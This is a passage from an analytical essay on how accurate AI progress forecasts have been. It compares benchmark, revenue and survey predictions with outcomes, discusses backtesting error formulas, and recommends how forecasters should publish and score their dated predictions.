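The audit is a preprint by a single author, Costa, who chose the 62 systems partly to suit the abandoned forecast and lists four known omissions. METR's 73 percent share is specific to this collection and would be smaller in one with more results from other testers. The shortage of compute figures is less likely to result from the choice of systems, because developers of the leading closed models seldom publish those figures. Those developers have much fuller records, so the shortage limits what outsiders can test more than what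 the companies can.

### Short-range forecasts

Forecasts that name a test and a date one or two years away avoid some of these problems. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best AI scores on several benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. These included the MMLU forecast that Chinchilla beat. The miss on MATH, a set of competition problems, was much larger. Forecasters expected 12.7 percent in June 2022, and the result was 50.3 percent. The system that set the record came out on the day the forecast closed, so the miss would have been much smaller if the system had come out a day later.

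In *AI Forecasting: Two Years In*, Steinhardt (2023) scored a second round of forecasts, including his own. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both well within the range he expected. He had also published his reasoning, and found that he had forgotten that larger models would be trained on more data, although his MATH forecast still came out well. The score alone would not have revealed this mistake, and errors that offset each other in one year's forecast may not do so in the next.

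The Forecasting Research Institute has scored 38 of the 172 questions in its 2022 tournament. The four AI results below came sooner or higher than most participants expected. The last column divides the experts' probability by the superforecasters':

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
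| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

If the four results were independent, multiplying their ratios would shift the odds towards the experts by a factor of 65. But all four depend heavily on how fast language models improved. If they amount to a single surprise, a typical ratio of just under 3 is a better guide. The strength of the evidence for the experts therefore depends mostly on how much the questions overlap, which we can't tell from the scores.

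Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on these questions and their views on risks by 2100. Those views concern catastrophes, so the finding is only indirect evidence about AI timelines. But it is a reason not to assume that the most accurate short-range forecasters are also the most accurate about long-range dates.

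### One good year on benchmarks

Forecasters did better on 2025. At the start of that year, 421 people predicted several AI results for its end, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened. The last column below divides the actual gain by the expected gain, so 1 means that progress matched the forecast:

| Test | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Actual gain / expected gain |
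|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software fixes) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |

These are good forecasts, given how much the scores moved. The ratios are rough, partly because OpenAI's o3 raised some starting scores while the survey was open. Measuring from o3's 71.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified lowers that benchmark's ratio from 0.8 to about 0.6.

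The participants were mostly early in their careers, and half of them expected human-level machines in 2030 or earlier. That half scored about as well as those who gave later dates, so a year of benchmark results did little to show which group was right about the date. Epoch AI's explanation is that people can expect the same scores but disagree about what high scores mean for real work, and it gives Lifland and Erdil as an example. Accurate benchmark forecasts will not settle that disagreement, however many there are.

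The same forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to be earning at a combined rate of $16 billion a year by the end of 2025, and the actual rate was $30.4 billion. The survey gave them a starting figure of $4.7 billion that relied on old numbers for OpenAI, so they were in effect predicting 3.4-fold growth. The same growth from the true starting rate of about $6.4 billion would have given $22 billion. On a logarithmic scale, the outdated starting figure accounts for about half of the miss, and faster growth than expected accounts for the rest.

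Forecasts for 2026 again mostly underestimated progress. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year by December, and Todd reports that they had passed $100 billion by July. In August 2025 Todd forecast a score of 32 percent on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of his fellow panellists expected. The best score was 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Months before Todd's forecast, the median participant in the other survey had predicted 40 percent for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. An estimate of how far off forecasters are therefore depends a good deal on which forecasters one asks.

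The estimate also depends on how one averages the errors. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the scenario's numerical predictions with events. Averaging by category put progress at 58 to 66 percent of the predicted pace. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, though they considered this a worse guide. The scenario allowed 23 months from publication to a superhuman coder, which would become 40 months at 58 percent of the predicted pace and 27 months at 84 percent. Because the same evidence can give dates about a year apart, a forecaster should choose the averaging method before seeing the results.

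### Backtests on other technologies

Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. Anyone can also test this kind of extrapolation on decades of old data. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) did this with the costs of 53 technologies. For each point in the record, they used the few years before it to forecast later costs, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

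In their basic model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes by a steady amount each year plus a random shock. *K* is the typical size of the shock. The forecaster estimates the steady amount by averaging *m* past yearly changes, then projects it *τ* years ahead. The variance of the forecast error is:

variance = K² × (τ + τ² / m)

The first term comes from future shocks, which partly cancel, so their combined variance grows only in proportion to *τ*. The second comes from the error in the estimated yearly rate, which repeats every year, so its variance grows with the square of *τ*. The two terms are equal when *τ* equals *m*. If a forecast looks further ahead than its record goes back, error in the estimated rate therefore adds more uncertainty than future shocks do.

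Farmer and Lafond found that the errors grew with time roughly as the theory predicts. When they divided each error by its predicted size, the distributions were similar even for technologies as different as chemicals and electronics. In the real data, shocks tended to carry over from one year to the next, which made the errors larger than the basic formula implies. Farmer and Lafond also derived a version of the formula that allows for this carryover.

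The same formula works for time horizons if *K* is in doublings. Suppose the typical yearly shock is one doubling, an illustrative value, and that horizons double every 3.6 months. The table converts the typical error (one standard deviation) into months:

| Years ahead | Six years of data | Two years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3 | 8 months | 10 months |
| 5 | 11 months | 15 months |
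| 10 | 19 months | 28 months |

Errors of this size would make the uncertainty in AI timelines look quite manageable, but the table leaves out two of the larger problems. The formula assumes that the underlying rate never changes, but the growth of time horizons sped up in 2024. A forecast made at the start of that year by extending the old trend, with four years of data, would have been about 3.5 doublings too low two years later, twice the typical error the formula gives for such a forecast. Using only data since 2024 avoids the old rate but leaves less than three years of data.

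The formula also treats the target, the time horizon an automated coder needs, as known. If that horizon is uncertain by a factor of three, the forecast could be off by another 1.6 doublings, or nearly six months, in either direction. A backtest of time horizons can't reduce this uncertainty, because nobody has yet observed the target.

The 53 technologies also provide little evidence about whether the basic claim is wrong. Farmer and Lafond dropped records that showed no clear improvement, which is sensible for studying how trends vary but excludes technologies that never progressed. Their method estimates how far a continuing trend will stray from a forecast, not how likely the trend is to stop producing the ability people care about.

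A close fit to past data is weaker evidence than a backtest. METR's original exponential curve explained 98 percent of the variation in the logarithms of its time horizons, but that did not rule out the levelling-off curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to nearly the same set of models.

### What repeated surveys can show

We can learn something about the size of the error from surveys before the event happens. If two groups give different median dates for the same milestone, at least one date must be off by half the difference or more.

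*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or journals. The respondents gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A survey one year earlier had put that date at 2060, so at least one of the two medians must be off by at least 6.5 years. For the full automation of labour, the median moved from 2164 to 2116, so at least one of those must be off by at least 24 years. The errors could be larger, since both surveys could be wrong in the same direction.

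Part of such a shift may come from the method. Sarma and colleagues note that different ways of asking about the same milestone can move the answer by 10 to 15 years. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that analysts must also fit a full distribution to the few pairs of years and probabilities each respondent gives, then combine the distributions. Both steps require judgement. If three people's medians are 2030, 2040 and 2150, for example, the middle answer is 2040 and the average is 2073.

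AI Impacts, the organisation behind these surveys, ran another in December 2024, according to its methods *FAQ*. Todd reports that the median respondent expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI published its system's proof for the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years earlier. This is the clearest measured error in any of these surveys, but it concerns mathematics, where AI has improved fastest, so it would be rash to assume that the respondents' other dates are also 28 years too late.

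A newer panel surveys the same people again, which helps to distinguish changes of mind from changes in who responded. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from 20 April to 11 May. The panel's definition of artificial general intelligence is demanding but fairly clear. A commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The milestone counts as reached when more than half of the panel agrees that it has been.

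The median expert's date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. But the question asked experts to assume that the milestone would arrive before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 percent likely. Someone who held all these views would give the milestone a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50 percent chance by around 2057. Quoting 2050 as the expert forecast leaves out the 20 percent chance that the milestone doesn't arrive before 2100, part of which may reflect doubt about the basic claim.

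Within weeks, AI had almost reached the time horizon that the panel forecast for the end of the year. METR's longest time horizon at 80 percent success was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected a horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach eight hours about five months after the Mythos result. Naam's conversion from capability scores implies that the best models had passed eight hours by September, though this estimate is indirect.

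Experts can be wrong by years about time horizons and still be right about 2050, if long benchmark tasks turn out to be a poor guide to whole occupations. But the two forecasts share an assumption about the speed of progress, so if time horizons grow unexpectedly fast, experts should at least widen their range around 2050.

### How much a few errors can tell

A small number of results leaves the typical size of the error uncertain, even if each result is clear. The 2025 survey had seven questions with numerical answers: five on benchmarks, one on revenue and one on public concern. Suppose a forecaster's seven errors are on a common scale, independent and normally distributed, with a measured standard deviation of *s*. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true standard deviation then runs from s × √(6 / 14.45) to s × √(6 / 1.24), or from 0.64 to 2.2 times the measured value. The 6 is one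 less than the number of errors, and 14.45 and 1.24 come from the chi-squared distribution.

| Number of independent errors | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 × measured | 6.3 × measured |
| 7 | 0.64 × measured | 2.2 × measured |
| 20 | 0.76 × measured | 1.5 × measured |
| 50 | 0.84 × measured | 1.2 × measured |

If a forecaster's typical error over seven forecasts is ten months, their true typical error could plausibly be anywhere from six months to almost two years. The upper limit is further from ten months than the lower one because a few lucky forecasts can easily make a poor method look precise. If the errors share a cause, as they did for the tournament's four AI results, seven forecasts may give no more information than three independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about six times the measured error.

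Stated ranges are hard to check for the same reason. Todd made five formal forecasts, and two results fell outside his intervals. If these were 80 percent intervals and the results were independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss at least two out of five about a quarter of the time. Both misses were in the same direction, which is more telling, but two misses are too few to establish a bias.

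### What a forecaster should publish

Costa lists what a dated forecast should report, including an operational target, the version of each benchmark, the model's tools and computing budget, and how much the sources depend on one another. Tools, for example, can change a score considerably. A reader of Steinhardt's second review noted that a version of GPT-4 that could run code soon reached 84.3 percent on MATH, compared with the 69.6 percent that counted in June 2023. The forecast's rules excluded calculators, so the higher score would not have counted even if it had come in time.

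A forecaster should also publish the present level, growth rate and required level used to calculate an arrival date, with a range for each. The date alone doesn't show which input was wrong. With all three, others could work out how much each contributed to the error in an AI timeline, as they can in the revenue example, where the stale starting figure and the underestimated growth each explain about half of the miss.

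The growth rate can then be turned into forecasts that come due well before the final date. Suppose one forecaster expects time horizons to double every four months and another every seven. Starting from 40 hours, they would predict the following:

| Time from now | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 113 hours | 72 hours | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 320 hours | 131 hours | 2.4 |
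| 24 months | 2,560 hours | 431 hours | 5.9 |

If a new measurement can be off by a factor of two, it can't reliably separate the forecasts in the first nine months. After two years even a poor measurement should separate them, provided that METR or someone else still has long enough tasks. So the forecasters should agree now on how to connect the old test to its replacement, and ask for some models to be run on both.

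A forecast needs to give several percentiles, such as the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th, rather than only a median, if it is to be scored. Anyone can then see where each result fell in the distribution, as Steinhardt did, and compare results across questions with different units. Over many independent forecasts, about a tenth of the results should fall below the 10th percentile and a tenth above the 90th. Costa also recommends a proper scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they actually believe. Under the logarithmic rule, a forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. The difference between two forecasters' scores is then the logarithm of the factor by which the result should change the odds that one is right rather than the other.

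A forecast should give the probability that the milestone never arrives separately from the distribution of dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes close to this by asking first whether the milestone will arrive before 2100 and then when. Without that separation, a forecaster who no longer believes in scaling and one who only expects slower growth can publish the same later median.

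Old forecasts should stay public and unedited, with the date and reason for each revision beside them. A forecaster who revises every quarter will almost always have a recent forecast that looks reasonable. The fair test is to choose a fixed interval in advance, such as two years before each result, and score the forecast in place then.
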